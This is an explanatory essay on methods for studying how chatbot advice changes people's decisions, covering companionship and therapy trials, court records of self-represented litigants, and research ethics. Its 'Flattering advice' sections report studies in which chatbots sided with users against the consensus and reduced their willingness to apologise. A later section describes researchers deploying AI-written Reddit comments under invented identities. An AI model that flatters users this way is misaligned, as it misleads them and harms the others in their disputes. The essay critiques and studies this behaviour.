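### Chatting for days or weeks

People who use a chatbot regularly may come to rely on it in ways that a single conversation can't reveal. In *Tailored to you*, Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026) had participants discuss relationships with a chatbot for 15 to 20 minutes a day for five days, and analysed data from the 992 who completed all five. The chatbot remembered the previous days' conversations for one group, had a profile based on a long survey for another, and had neither for a third.

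People felt closer to the chatbot each day and became more willing to take its advice, whichever version they had. Personalisation made no clear difference to closeness. After the first conversation, people with either personalised version were less willing to take its advice than the control group, by roughly 0.4 standard deviations. Personal information can't explain this in the memory group, because on the first day the chatbot had nothing to remember. The likely cause is the extra instructions given to the personalised versions, so researchers should check what else changes when they switch on a feature.

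Akbulut and colleagues also report that people with the memory version or the plain version became less comfortable asking other humans for advice. No group went without a chatbot, so the trial can't show that the conversations caused this. The differences between versions are stronger evidence, because people were assigned to versions at random. People whose chatbot had the survey profile ended the week about 0.3 standard deviations more comfortable asking experts for advice than people with the plain version.

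Researchers at MIT and OpenAI ran a longer trial, first described in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (2025). The 981 people in the analysis used ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks and sent more than 300,000 messages. The researchers randomly assigned them to talk about personal topics, non-personal topics or anything they liked. The first report focused on outcomes such as loneliness and emotional dependence on the chatbot. In *AI emotional support is better only when chosen*, Shi, Fang and colleagues (2026) used the same trial to study whether people would turn to AI, a human, both or neither with a personal issue.

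| Topic of the daily chats | Would turn to AI, before and after | Would turn to a human, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Personal | 31.6% → 43.2% | 82.6% → 72.3% |
| Anything | 24.9% → 34.4% | 80.5% → 75.1% |
| Non-personal | 20.2% → 19.0% | 83.1% → 81.6% |

The active control works well here because all three groups used ChatGPT every day. The differences between them therefore reflect what they talked about rather than use alone.

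However, the share who would turn to AI was already 11 points higher in the personal group than in the non-personal group before the first chat. If the groups were of similar size, chance would rarely produce such a large gap. Dropout may have caused it. The researchers enrolled 2,539 people but excluded anyone who missed too many chats or surveys, and people who disliked discussing personal matters with a chatbot may have been more likely to leave the personal group. Shi and colleagues adjusted for people's starting preferences, but dropout could also have made the groups differ in ways that nobody measured.

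In two shorter experiments, Shi and colleagues asked people whether they would rather discuss an emotional experience with an AI or a human stranger, then randomly assigned them to talk to one or the other for five minutes. People rated the AI clearly above the human partner only if they had wanted to talk to an AI. In the UK trial, everyone had to talk to a chatbot, including people who would never have chosen one. A trial like this may therefore underestimate how helpful chatbots seem to people who seek them out. Researchers can check this by asking people what they prefer before randomly assigning them.

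Shi and colleagues acknowledge that they asked people whom they would turn to but did not track whom they actually turned to. A participant could say on the final survey that she preferred ChatGPT and still turn to her brother instead.

### Therapy chatbots

Trials of therapy chatbots usually measure symptoms. In *Randomized trial of a generative AI chatbot for mental health treatment* (2025), Heinz and colleagues tested Therabot, developed at Dartmouth College, on 210 adults with symptoms of depression, anxiety or eating disorders. They gave 106 people access immediately and asked the other 104 to wait eight weeks.

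Dartmouth's *First Therapy Chatbot Trial Yields Mental Health Benefits* (2025) reports the best-known result, a 51 percent reduction in depression among Therabot users after eight weeks. According to Psychiatric News (2025), users' scores on a 27-point depression scale fell by 6.13 points in the first four weeks, while the scores of people waiting for access fell by 2.63. The estimated effect of access is therefore 3.5 points, and about 43 percent of the users' improvement over those four weeks would probably have happened without Therabot.

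Dartmouth also quotes one of the researchers comparing the results with those of standard therapy, but no group in the trial received therapy from a human. Users spent about six hours with Therabot on average, and the researchers prompted them to use it daily for the first four weeks. People would probably use it less without those prompts. *I Just Don't Want to Be a Burden* notes that people use self-directed mental health tools far less in ordinary life than in trials.

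Distress after a breakup also tends to fade with time. *Can AI Help You Get Over Your Breakup?* (2026) tested a single session with a chatbot that helped people reconsider their beliefs about the breakup. Among the 173 people who answered a month later, distress had fallen by 9.84 points in the chatbot group and 7.26 in the control group. The gap had been larger after a week, so if the researchers had stopped then, they would have reported a larger benefit than the one that lasted.

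A lower symptom score doesn't show what someone decided. A person who feels better after using a chatbot may book a therapy appointment or cancel one. These trials were designed to measure symptoms and distress, and they were too small to measure such decisions well. If 20 percent of people with depression would normally start seeing a therapist within eight weeks, a trial of Therabot's size could reliably detect only a change of about 16 percentage points or more. Attendance is easier to study where a health service already records it. *Generative AI–Enabled Therapy Support Tool for Improved Clinical Outcomes and Patient Engagement* (Habicht, Dina and colleagues, 2025) examined how patients in England's National Health Service engaged with group therapy when they had an AI support tool, but it did not randomly assign patients to use the tool.

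### Flattering advice

Advice about a quarrel also affects the other person in it. Chatbots tend to take the user's side, which researchers call *sycophancy*. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) found that 11 leading models endorsed users' actions 49 percent more often than humans did. The researchers also gave the models 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where strangers vote on whether the writer behaved badly. In every post they chose, the vote had gone against the writer, but the models sided with the writer in 51 percent of cases.

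They then ran three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. In two of them, participants imagined being in a dispute and read a reply that either endorsed or criticised what they had done. In the third, 800 people recalled a dispute from their own lives and discussed it with a chatbot that either endorsed or criticised their actions. The table shows how much the endorsing version changed people's answers on seven-point scales, compared with the critical one.

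| | Invented dispute, first experiment | Invented dispute, second experiment | Participant's own dispute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belief that they were in the right | +2.04 | +1.53 | +1.04 |
| Willingness to make amends | −1.45 | −1.03 | −0.49 |

The effect on people's willingness to make amends was a third to a half as large for real disputes as for invented ones. People may hold firmer views about a quarrel they have lived through. But the experiments also differed in format, since participants read one reply about the invented disputes and had a conversation about the real ones.

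Cheng and colleagues also examined letters that participants wrote to the other person. After critical advice, 75 percent of participants apologised or admitted fault in their letters, compared with 50 percent after endorsing advice. A letter is closer to behaviour than a rating is, but writing an apology for researchers is much easier than sending one.

Some of these differences may come from the criticism rather than the flattery, because the experiments had no neutral version. Cheng and colleagues explain that they left one out because participants often took neutral replies as approval. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) compared flattering with neutral advice in an experiment with 1,099 people. After one conversation, the flattered group did not blame the other person more, or consider that person's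 perspective less, than the neutral group did. These outcomes differ from willingness to apologise, so the two studies don't contradict each other, but the result makes it more likely that criticism produced part of the effect.

*AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026) tested a wider range of decisions. The standard model flattered users, but talking to it still brought their choices closer together on average and made them more accurate where there was a right answer. Making the model more flattering reduced this convergence. A flattering chatbot can therefore still be better than none for some decisions, though according to the paper, flattery may matter more where people's identity is involved.

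**The objection to the human comparison.** Shaoshuai Meng of Peking University argues in a letter to *Science*, quoted in Simanaitis's *Consequences of A.I. Sycophancy* (2026), that highly rated online comments and expert answers may not represent how people respond to each other in real life. A friend, for example, might also flatter you. Cheng and colleagues reply in *Social calibration of sycophantic AI—Response* that no single human comparison is ideal. They chose people with no stake in the dispute because users often see AI as a neutral outsider, and they got similar results with paid online raters. They agree that nobody knows how AI compares with close friends.

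Reddit is also an imperfect standard for good advice, because its most popular answers are not necessarily the best. Kumar, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *When AI Gives Advice*, asked people with experience of giving advice, such as teachers and counsellors, to compare replies to 50 Reddit posts without knowing who had written each reply. These raters preferred replies from GPT-4o and GPT-5 to the top-voted human replies. The posts were about self-discipline, so the result doesn't show that the models judge quarrels better.

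Meng's objection applies to the claim that chatbots flatter people more than humans do, but not to the comparison between the endorsing and critical versions, because the researchers assigned those at random.

In a separate three-week trial, Ibrahim and colleagues assigned 1,364 people to discuss personal matters every other day with a flattering, neutral or challenging chatbot, or to use no chatbot. Participants with the flattering chatbot were less satisfied with their real-world social interactions than those with the neutral one (5.51 versus 5.70 out of 7), but they did not report spending less time with other people. If the researchers had measured only satisfaction, readers might have assumed that the flattered participants were withdrawing from their friends.

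### A field test with real disputes

To find out how flattering advice affects real disputes, researchers would need to reach people before those disputes end. In an earlier version of the paper, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) explain that they asked participants for past conflicts that were ambiguous and fairly low-stakes, partly to avoid upsetting them. Participants could report what they felt willing to do, but in many cases it was probably too late to do it.

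A field test could recruit regular chatbot users in advance and randomise the chatbot's behaviour when each user first asks about a current quarrel. The test would need flattering, neutral and critical versions of the chatbot, and ideally a group with no chatbot. Researchers should decide who is eligible before the chatbot replies.

The main outcomes should be things people do, such as whether the participant contacted the other person and apologised within a month, and whether the two are still speaking after three months. An apology isn't always the right result, because the other person may have been at fault or may be abusive. Independent judges could read both sides' accounts, without knowing which version the participant had used, and decide who owed whom an apology. Researchers could then count missing apologies separately from unnecessary ones.

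If half of participants would normally apologise, the sample-size formula from the hospital trial gives about 64 people per group to detect a difference of 25 percentage points, like the one in the letters. If the effect on real apologies were 5 points, the trial would need about 1,600 per group. That number would double to 3,200 if the judges found the participant at fault in only half of the disputes.

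The other person may be asking a chatbot too. If both chatbots flatter their users, each side may become more certain and neither may apologise. The trial would still measure the effect of changing one person's chatbot, but this effect could be much smaller than the effect of changing everyone's.

### Checking what people say they did

Even a well-designed field test would depend on participants' own accounts. Researchers can make those accounts more reliable, for example by sending a few questions to people's phones every day or two instead of waiting three weeks to ask what happened.

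Suppose a chatbot advises a man to tell his manager that his workload is too heavy. Three weeks later, he says he followed the advice. Short surveys during those weeks might show that he drafted an email on the second day, never sent it, and mentioned the problem briefly in a meeting two weeks later. They would also show whether he spoke to his wife first. If he did, her advice may have mattered more than the chatbot's.

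The questions need to suit what researchers are measuring. Moods change quickly, so it makes sense to ask how someone feels now. An apology may happen only once, so researchers should ask whether it has happened since the last survey the person answered. Otherwise, they could miss the apology if the person skipped one survey.

Frequent surveys may miss the most important days, because a person in the middle of an argument is unlikely to stop and answer one. Asking someone every day whether they have called their mother may also prompt them to call her. If every group gets the same surveys, the comparison between groups remains fair, but the result may not apply to people who get no reminders. Researchers can test for this by giving a randomly chosen part of each group only the final survey.

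Repeated surveys also don't stop people from describing themselves inaccurately. In the study by Akbulut and colleagues, people whose chatbot had a memory did not describe their conversations as more intimate than other participants did, but the number of personal details in their messages rose faster.

Researchers can learn what people did outside the chat by interviewing someone else who was there, such as a partner. In the invented example below, 1,000 people who used a flattering chatbot and 1,000 who used a neutral one report whether they apologised after a quarrel, and researchers also ask the person they quarrelled with.

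| | Flattering chatbot | Neutral chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Say they apologised | 500 of 1,000 | 550 of 1,000 |
| The other person confirms it | 300 of the 500 | 440 of the 550 |
| Share with a confirmed apology | 30% | 44% |

The participants' own reports suggest a difference of 5 points, but the confirmed apologies differ by 14. This could happen if flattered people were more likely to count "I'm sorry you feel that way" as an apology. Interviewing everyone's partner would be expensive, but a random sample of partners from each group would be enough to estimate how often the two accounts disagree. Both groups must be sampled because the chatbot may change how people describe what they did.

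Partners' feelings affect what they notice and report. Someone who is still angry may deny that there was an apology, or may not have noticed it. The interviewer should therefore ask what happened without revealing what the participant said or which chatbot they used. Partners in the worst relationships may also be the least likely to agree to take part. In some cases, even asking them would reveal that the participant had been discussing the relationship with a chatbot.

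With a client's permission, counsellors can confirm whether the client came to appointments, stopped coming, or said that a chatbot had influenced a decision. But counsellors see only people who have sought help, so they can't tell researchers about someone who talked to a chatbot and never booked a first appointment.

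## Using records when access cannot be randomised

Courts record every lawsuit, so suing is one of the few personal decisions that researchers can count in full, even among people who would not answer a survey. But access to ChatGPT was not randomised, because the whole public could use it from November 2022. Researchers who want to know whether chatbots lead people to sue therefore have to find a comparison within the records.

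Two studies use court records this way to look at people who go to US federal court without a lawyer, known as *pro se* litigants. Shah and Levy (2026), in *Access to Justice in the Age of AI*, analysed more than 4.5 million cases from fiscal years 2005 to 2026, excluding prisoners' petitions. For most of that time, about 11 percent of cases involved someone without a lawyer. The share was still 11.4 percent in fiscal 2023, then rose to 14.5 percent in 2024 and 16.8 percent in 2025. Cohen-Sasson (2026), in *The New Pro Se*, used about 2.8 million filings and counted only plaintiffs. The average share without a lawyer was 11.33 percent before ChatGPT's release and 16.94 percent afterwards.

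Both studies rely heavily on the same federal database, so they are not independent confirmations. The closeness of their final figures is also a coincidence, since Shah and Levy's 16.8 percent describes a single year and Cohen-Sasson's 16.94 percent is an average over nearly three years.

### Before and after

The simplest method, called an *interrupted time series*, extends the earlier trend and measures how far later figures depart from it. Cohen-Sasson fitted a line to the quarters before ChatGPT's release, when the share of plaintiffs without a lawyer was growing by 0.08 percentage points a year. Afterwards it grew by 3.0 points a year. There was no clear jump at the release, but by the end of fiscal 2025 the share was about eight points above the old line. We would expect a gradual climb if people took up chatbots gradually.

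This method can't separate the effects of chatbots from those of everything else that changed after November 2022. Georgetown Law's *A Response to Access to Justice in the Age of AI* argues for this reason that Shah and Levy's paper can't prove AI caused the rise in self-represented filings. It points to growing household debt and to federal agencies that stopped enforcing consumer and civil rights law in 2025, leaving people to bring their own cases. It also says that between 2008 and 2012, around the Great Recession and before these chatbots existed, self-represented filings rose by 42 percent and went from 10 to 14 percent of the total.

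Shah and Levy acknowledge that their study is descriptive and don't claim to have identified a causal effect. But some of the rival explanations fit the records better than others.

Shah and Levy describe the national share as steady at about 11 percent through the recession years, which conflicts with Georgetown Law's reading. Cohen-Sasson's flat trend is consistent with either account, because a rise followed by a fall can produce a flat line. Shah and Levy's own district figures give Georgetown Law's reading some support. Of the 90 districts they list, 40 had their highest pre-chatbot count between 2009 and 2013, compared with the 30 expected if the peaks were spread evenly over the 15 years. So more people probably do go to court without a lawyer when the economy is weak. But the recent rise is larger. In fiscal 2025, 80 of the 94 districts matched or exceeded their highest earlier year,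 even though unemployment was far lower than in 2009.

Debt collection can't explain the rise. Georgetown Law argues that people who fall behind on their debts get sued and can't afford a lawyer. Those people would be defendants, but the number of cases in which only the defendant had no lawyer fell from 4,650 a year to 3,896, while cases in which only the plaintiff had none roughly doubled, from 19,705 to 39,167. Cohen-Sasson also found that the share of self-represented plaintiffs with a fee waiver, which courts give to people who can't pay, fell from 42.3 to 35.9 percent. Hardship could still play a part, because some plaintiffs may earn too much for a waiver and too little for a lawyer.

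**The retreat of federal enforcement** came too late to explain the first part of the rise. Self-represented cases averaged 23,210 a year up to fiscal 2022 and reached 31,478 in fiscal 2024. They then rose to 41,490 in fiscal 2025, a year that fell mostly after the change of administration in January. More than half of the total increase therefore came in a year when the retreat could have contributed, and a before-and-after comparison can't show how much of that part was due to AI.

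The rise also appeared in nearly every state. That rules out local causes, such as a new help desk in one courthouse, but national politics or the economy could still explain it.

### Subtracting one change from another

Researchers can estimate the effect of chatbots better if they have a comparison group that chatbots should affect less. *Difference-in-differences* means measuring the change in each group and subtracting one change from the other. This removes the effect of anything that changes both groups by the same amount.

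Shah and Levy ranked 86 types of case by how often people represented themselves before chatbots were available, then split them into halves with about the same number of cases. The "simple" half includes civil rights, foreclosure and employment disputes, and the "complex" half includes patents, product liability and insurance. Case types for which the courts publish a standard complaint form made up 63 percent of the simple half and none of the complex half. A chatbot that drafts documents should help most in cases where the main task is producing a well-drafted document.

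Shah and Levy plot the two groups without doing the subtraction, but their published figures allow a rough version:

| Share of cases with a self-represented party | Average, fiscal 2015–2022 | Fiscal 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple case types | 22.9% | 31% | +8.1 points |
| Complex case types | 5.3% | 7% | +1.7 points |
| Difference between the changes | | | +6.4 points |

The 6.4 points are the effect of chatbots only if both shares would have risen by the same number of points without chatbots. Nobody can check this *parallel-trends assumption* directly, and there are several reasons to doubt it here.

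The first is the unit of measurement. Self-representation rose by many more percentage points in the simple cases than in the others, but it grew by nearly the same proportion in both groups, about a third. If a weak economy normally raises self-representation by the same proportion everywhere, the table gives no evidence of a chatbot effect.

Shah and Levy's own theory shows why that is a real possibility. In their model, people go without a lawyer when a lawyer is worth less to them than the price. A chatbot reduces what a lawyer is worth to them, but an equal rise in lawyers' prices would lead exactly the same people to go without one. Either change has a larger effect where many people were already close to going without a lawyer, and the researchers chose the simple group on that basis. The pattern in the table could therefore result from either better chatbots or less affordable lawyers.

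Some events also affect only one group of cases. Civil rights cases are in the simple group, so if a government stops bringing them, that group's numbers alone may rise. Shah and Levy also put petitions from detained immigrants in the simple group. Focal News' *Colorado Federal Court Braces for 7,000 Civil Filings* (2026) reports that one federal court expects its caseload to double this year, partly because of such petitions. If people without lawyers file more than about a third of the extra petitions, the share of simple cases filed without a lawyer will rise even if no detainee uses a chatbot.

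The comparison group may also contain AI-assisted cases. In Vermont, self-represented cases rose from about 45 a year to 1,121 in fiscal 2024 because online communities were sharing instructions for suing the immigration service over slow applications. One Reddit guide included instructions to have Microsoft's chatbot draft the suit and pay a lawyer $150 to check it. Nearly all of these cases are of a type that Shah and Levy class as complex. By a rough calculation, they account for about 1 of the 1.7 percentage points by which the complex share rose, so subtracting that rise removes some of the effect the comparison is meant to measure. Without Vermont, the complex share would have grown by perhaps an eighth, compared with a third for the simple share.

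The estimate also depends on the comparison group. In Cohen-Sasson's figures for broad case categories, the share of civil rights cases with self-represented litigants rose by 7.4 points. Subtracting the change in intellectual property cases leaves a rise of 7.3 points, while using contract cases instead leaves 4.2 and using Social Security cases, where the share fell, leaves 9.8.

Docket entries provide stronger evidence. Shah and Levy counted these entries, which include every motion, response and order that a court logs, in the first 180 days of each case. They rose from 16.4 to 24.3 per case in simple cases with a self-represented party, but only from 19.0 to 19.2 in complex ones. This difference is large in both absolute and relative terms, and it is hard to see why debt or more expensive lawyers would make people file more papers once they are in court.

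Researchers could test the design by running the same subtraction on records from 2008 to 2012. If simple cases also pulled ahead of complex ones in those years, hard times alone can produce the pattern, and the size of the earlier gap would suggest how much to subtract from the recent one.

### Counting AI-written complaints

Shah and Levy also looked for AI-written text in the complaints themselves. They drew 200 complaints at random from each year between 2019 and 2026 and ran them through Pangram, a commercial program that estimates whether a machine wrote a text. It flagged 1 of the 800 complaints from 2019 to 2022, then 1.0 percent in 2023, 3.5 percent in 2024, 10.5 percent in 2025 and 18.0 percent in early 2026.

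Georgetown Law objects that such detectors make mistakes. Two kinds matter. A false positive is human writing that the program flags, and a false negative is AI writing that it misses. If researchers know both rates, they can correct the count:

true share = (flagged share − false-positive rate) / (detection rate − false-positive rate)

The detection rate is the share of AI-written texts that the program catches. The table applies the formula to the 18 percent.

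| False-positive rate | Detection rate | True share of AI-written complaints |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 97% | 18% |
| 5% | 97% | 14% |
| 10% | 97% | 9% |
| 0.1% | 50% | 36% |

The program wrongly flagged about 0.1 percent of the complaints filed before ChatGPT's release, or at most 0.7 percent allowing for chance. A false-positive rate of 10 percent would account for half of the apparent AI use. For false positives to explain the rise, the program would have to have become over a hundred times more likely to flag human writing. Georgetown Law cites research in which detectors often flagged writing by non-native English speakers, so a change in who sues could raise the rate somewhat, but not plausibly by that much.

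False negatives are the larger uncertainty, because complaints from before ChatGPT can't be used to measure them. Georgetown Law cites a test in which paraphrasing cut a detector's success rate from 70.3 to 4.6 percent. This criticism is sound, but it implies that Shah and Levy underestimated AI use.

The settings of a detector can matter even more. Stanford HAI's *AI Might Be Flooding State Court Houses* describes a study of complaints in four state courts, in which one detector flagged between 10 and 98 percent of the same Santa Clara County complaints, depending on its settings. The researchers therefore calibrated their detectors on filings in which judges had found invented citations, where AI use was almost certain, and on filings from before ChatGPT. They estimate that more than a third of the Santa Clara complaints they examined from 2026 involved AI. KQED's *AI Is Drafting More Bay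 Area Lawsuits, Especially for People Without Lawyers* reports a similar figure for San Francisco and notes that neither figure includes debt collection cases. People who file invented citations may be unusually careless users, so detectors calibrated on their filings may miss people who edit what the chatbot wrote.

None of these figures is the share of self-represented people who use AI. Shah and Levy's sample includes complaints by lawyers, although Georgetown Law describes it as self-represented filings. It probably contains too few self-represented filings, because lawyers, journalists and researchers supply most of the archive it comes from. Cohen-Sasson scored 12,842 complaints by people without lawyers on three features typical of AI writing: even sentence lengths, certain frequently used words and a varied vocabulary. Some older complaints also scored highly, so Cohen-Sasson subtracted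 the share that did. This left 13.9 percent of freely written complaints and 4.3 percent of those on standard court forms.

Even a perfect detector of AI-written text would find only people who had a chatbot write their court filings. It would miss someone who asks a chatbot whether to sue, is persuaded, and fills in the form by hand. It would also find people who had already decided to sue and may have used a chatbot only to save typing. Detection can therefore show that people use AI in court filings, but not how many of them would have sued without it.

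### Did the litigants fare better?

Recent cases make outcomes hard to compare because the slower ones have not finished yet. Suppose half of all cases take 6 months and half take 18. A researcher who looks at finished cases filed in the past year will see only the quick ones and may conclude that courts have sped up. Shah and Levy avoid this by including only cases filed at least 180 days before their data end, and counting what happened in the first 180 days of each case. They therefore can't tell how slower cases end.

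| How self-represented cases ended within 180 days | Before ChatGPT | After |
|---|---|---|
| Judge dismissed the case | 60% | 63% |
| Settlement | 20% | 23% |
| Self-represented party lost | 19% | 13% |
| Self-represented party won | under 1% | under 1% |

Shah and Levy see little change here, while Georgetown Law sees people losing less and settling more. A dismissal, like a loss, usually leaves a plaintiff with nothing, and the two together fell only from 79 to 76 percent. Still, the figures don't support the fear that chatbots fill the courts with hopeless cases. Cases ending within 180 days roughly doubled, from 2,000 a quarter to over 4,000, while settlements rose from 390 to over 900. About a quarter of the additional cases therefore ended in a settlement, a slightly higher share than before, though some defendants may have paid just to end a weak claim.

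Whether people are better off depends on what they would have done without a chatbot. For someone who would not have sued, a settlement is a gain, while a dismissal means losing months of effort and usually the $405 filing fee. Someone who would have hired a lawyer may have missed out on a better result. The records don't show who belongs to which group. In MLex's *AI Drives Spike In Pro Se Filings But Not Courtroom Success*, Levy said that self-represented people still very rarely win, and that it is unclear whether they are getting more access to justice.

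Cohen-Sasson compared recent complaints that looked AI-written with recent ones that did not. The AI-like complaints cited more law, with a median of 6.0 citations per 1,000 words against 4.4, but judges dismissed 61.1 percent of them, compared with 53.6 percent of the others. Among cases that reached a clear judgment, plaintiffs won 6.4 percent of those with AI-like complaints and 8.4 percent of the rest. The first figure represents about 3 wins in 47 cases, which is too few to be evidence of a difference.

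The 7.5-point gap in dismissals does not show that AI drafting gets cases thrown out, because people chose whether to use AI. Of the AI-like complaints, 79.4 percent came from people making their first appearance in the sample, compared with 70.2 percent of the others, and beginners may do worse however they write. The flag is also imprecise. By a rough calculation, about a fifth of the flagged complaints would have scored as highly before ChatGPT, and the comparison group includes AI users who were not flagged. If these errors were random, they would make the two groups look more alike than they are, and the true gap would be wider than the measured one. But people who naturally write even, formal sentences may also fare differently in court, in which case the measured gap could be too large or too small.

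More lawsuits can also affect people who never used a chatbot, because the number of judges is fixed. Docket entries from self-represented cases in a typical court had risen by 158 percent by spring 2025. Shah and Levy have so far found no slowdown in these cases.

### Outages, bans and staggered launches

Sometimes an accident or a government decision takes a chatbot away from some people but not others. Such *natural experiments* can be closer to random assignment than the release of ChatGPT was.

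When a chatbot goes down for a few hours, researchers could compare the number of calls to a medical helpline during the outage with the number at the same time in other weeks. They could then subtract the change over the same hours in places where few people use the chatbot. The cause of the outage must not also affect the number of calls. News about a virus, for example, could both overload the chatbot and lead more people to call the helpline.

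The main difficulty is that a single outage would change hospital visits very little. In the earlier worked example, the middle estimate was that 360,000 people a week change their decision about care after asking ChatGPT about a new symptom. A four-hour outage would affect about 8,600 of those decisions worldwide, or about 430 in a country with 5 percent of the users. If 60 percent of the changes were towards going to hospital and 40 percent away from it, the country's hospitals would see 86 fewer patients. If they normally saw 10,000 in four hours, that number would vary by chance by about 100 in either direction. Researchers would need to combine many outages, and even then would learn only about decisions that can't wait until the chatbot is working again.

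A national ban can remove access for weeks. Italy's data protection authority had ChatGPT blocked there for about four weeks in spring 2023, and researchers could compare Italian hospital visits or court filings in that month with those in Spain or France. But few people then relied on chatbots for medical or legal decisions, and those who did could get around the block by disguising their location. A ban on one chatbot today would affect more people, but many of them would switch to another, which is also a problem in trials of a single chatbot.

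**Staggered launches.** Companies often release a health or legal feature in one country or to one group of customers before others. Those still waiting can serve as a comparison group if the company did not choose the order for reasons related to the outcome. Launching first where doctors are scarce, for example, would make the comparison unreliable. Choosing the order by lot would solve this problem, and the organisers of the Pakistani court trial did so with their first group of judges.

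Staggered launches can produce misleading estimates even when the order is random. Suppose a legal feature increases the share of tenants who contest an eviction, and the share is 1 point higher than it would have been without the feature in the first year and 3 points higher in the second, as word spreads. North gets the feature in 2027 and South in 2028. Between those two years, South's share rises by 1 point and North's by 2. A researcher who uses North as the comparison group will calculate 1 − 2, or −1, and conclude that the feature discourages tenants from contesting evictions. The comparison group should include only places that don't have the feature yet.

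### What court records leave out

Court records only include disputes in which somebody files a case. If a chatbot tells a man that his claim is too old or too weak, he may drop it. If it helps a tenant write a letter, she may get her deposit back without a lawsuit. The records would miss both decisions, although the chatbot changed them, perhaps for the better.

Chatbots' net effect on the number of lawsuits is therefore the number of people they encouraged to sue minus the number they discouraged. In fiscal 2025 there were about 18,000 more self-represented cases than in an average year before ChatGPT. If chatbots caused the whole increase, they might have persuaded 18,000 people to sue and discouraged nobody, or persuaded 30,000 and discouraged 12,000. The second possibility involves more than twice as many changed decisions, but the records would be identical. These records also cover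 only federal courts, while state and local courts hear over 90 percent of civil cases.

Conversation logs include some people who dropped their claims, but not what they did next. A better approach is to start with a list of people who could sue, drawn up before they decide. In the United States, an employee who wants to sue over discrimination usually has to complain to a federal agency first. The agency then issues a notice that gives the employee 90 days to sue. With the agency's cooperation, researchers could work out what share of recipients sued each year. They could also ask a random sample of all recipients whom they had consulted, whether they had settled, and why they had or hadn't gone to court. The list would still leave out an employee who never complained after a chatbot told her that her treatment was legal.

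## Protecting participants without spoiling the study

Unlike an analysis of court records, which describe decisions already made, a trial that shows people a model's advice can lead them to choose badly. Researchers therefore add safeguards, but most safeguards change the situation they want to measure. If a doctor had been watching when the woman with the tight chest asked her chatbot for advice, he would have told her not to wait nine days. She would have been safer, but the researchers would not have learned that she skims past the line about rest.

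The table compares four studies that handled this conflict differently. In the last, a pilot that began in Utah in autumn 2026, an AI system prescribes acne treatments.

| Study | Safeguard | What researchers can't learn as a result |
|---|---|---|
| Clinics in Nigeria | The model's feedback never reached treatment | Whether it affects patients' health |
| UK advice trial | A filter replaced harmful replies before anyone saw them | What people do with harmful advice |
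| Google's AMIE in a Boston clinic | A physician watched every conversation | What patients do after talking to the chatbot alone |
| Utah acne pilot | Physicians approve prescriptions at first and check them afterwards later on | In the first stage, what happens when nobody catches a mistake |

### Who has to consent

In the AMIE study, Brodeur and colleagues obtained written consent from the patients. The clinicians consented too, because they received the transcripts before the visits. The invitation included a description of the risks and a statement that refusing would not affect the patients' care.

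Asking for consent affects who takes part. The clinic scheduled 1,452 urgent care visits during the study, and 140 eligible patients agreed by phone to join. Recruitment was slow, so the researchers raised the payment from $25 to $50. People over 60 made more than half of the clinic's urgent care visits, but about half of the participants were under 50. Patients also needed a laptop or desktop computer, so consent was not the only reason for the age difference.

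When a professional uses the model, the advice also affects someone else. A patient can refuse or ask for another clinician, but the parties to a lawsuit can't choose their judge. If either side could veto the tool, judges would use it only in the unusual cases where both sides accepted it. Researchers could instead get consent from the judges and permission from the courts, and publicly announce that some unnamed judges are using the tool. This is weaker than individual consent, but it becomes easier to defend if the judge still makes every decision and both sides can appeal.

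People can ask a chatbot for advice about a private quarrel without the other person's permission, but researchers need that permission to interview the other person.

Participants can also agree to join a study without knowing exactly what it tests. Researchers might tell them in the consent form that the chatbot comes in several versions and that some may try to influence the user. At the end, they explain everything and let people withdraw their data.

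### The Reddit experiment

Researchers at the University of Zurich did not ask for consent. Willison's *Unauthorized Experiment on CMV Involving AI-generated Comments* reports that they posted AI-written comments between November 2024 and March 2025 on r/changemyview, a Reddit forum where people state an opinion and invite others to argue against it. The Decoder's *Researchers used AI to manipulate Reddit users, scrapped study after backlash* reports 1,783 comments. The researchers measured success by counting the symbols that users award to commenters who change their view.

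Some of the accounts used false identities, including those of a rape victim, a trauma counsellor and a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter (Retraction Watch, *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns*, 2025).

The researchers told the forum's moderators that they could not have run the study if they had disclosed the AI. They said they had checked every comment for harmful content. They apologised for breaking the forum's rule against AI-generated comments but argued that the subject was important enough to justify doing so. Ho (2025), in *Reddit slams ‘unethical experiment’ that deployed secret AI bots in forum*, also reports that they argued earlier studies were too artificial.

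Casey Fiesler, an information scientist at the University of Colorado, replied that manipulating people through deception and without consent is not low risk. Sara Gilbert of Cornell University argued that the experiment had damaged the forum, because members can no longer trust that they are talking to people. The moderators said they gladly help researchers who ask first, but that this team had not asked and had manipulated members instead of just observing them.

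The university's ethics commission gave the lead researcher a formal warning. It also called the risks minimal and said suppressing the results would be disproportionate. After the public criticism, the university told Engadget that it would review its procedures and that the researchers had decided not to publish (*Researchers secretly experimented on Reddit users with AI-generated comments*, 2025). Reddit's chief lawyer said the company was considering legal action (404 Media, *Reddit Issuing 'Formal Legal Demands' Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment*).

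The Zurich team was right that artificial experiments can mislead. But the American study of covert persuasion about basic income shows that people can know they are in a study without knowing that they are being persuaded. That study could not have measured how people respond to an AI posing as a human stranger, so it doesn't fully answer the team's argument. Studies of advice don't need that deception, because people who consult a chatbot know what it is. Checking the comments for harmful content was no substitute for consent, since even a polite and accurate comment deceives its reader if the rape victim who supposedly wrote it doesn't exist.

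### Whether researchers may withhold access

Randomly assigning who gets a model is fair when nobody knows whether the model helps. For most uses, we still don't know. One example is the clinical tool in Kenya, whose trial found no clear effect on patients. Withholding ordinary care would be unfair. In the Boston study, all the patients kept the appointments they had already booked.

Researchers can withhold their own tool from the control group, but they shouldn't try to ban the free chatbots that people already use. A ban would take away something participants might need, and many would ignore it.

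Giving people a model can also be riskier than withholding it. In a trial of flattering advice, one group gets a chatbot that the researchers suspect is harmful. If it flatters no more than the chatbots people already use, the trial adds little to the risks of everyday life. Researchers would need a stronger justification for using a chatbot that flatters more than any on the market, and they should not assign people in violent relationships to it.

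### When a participant is in danger

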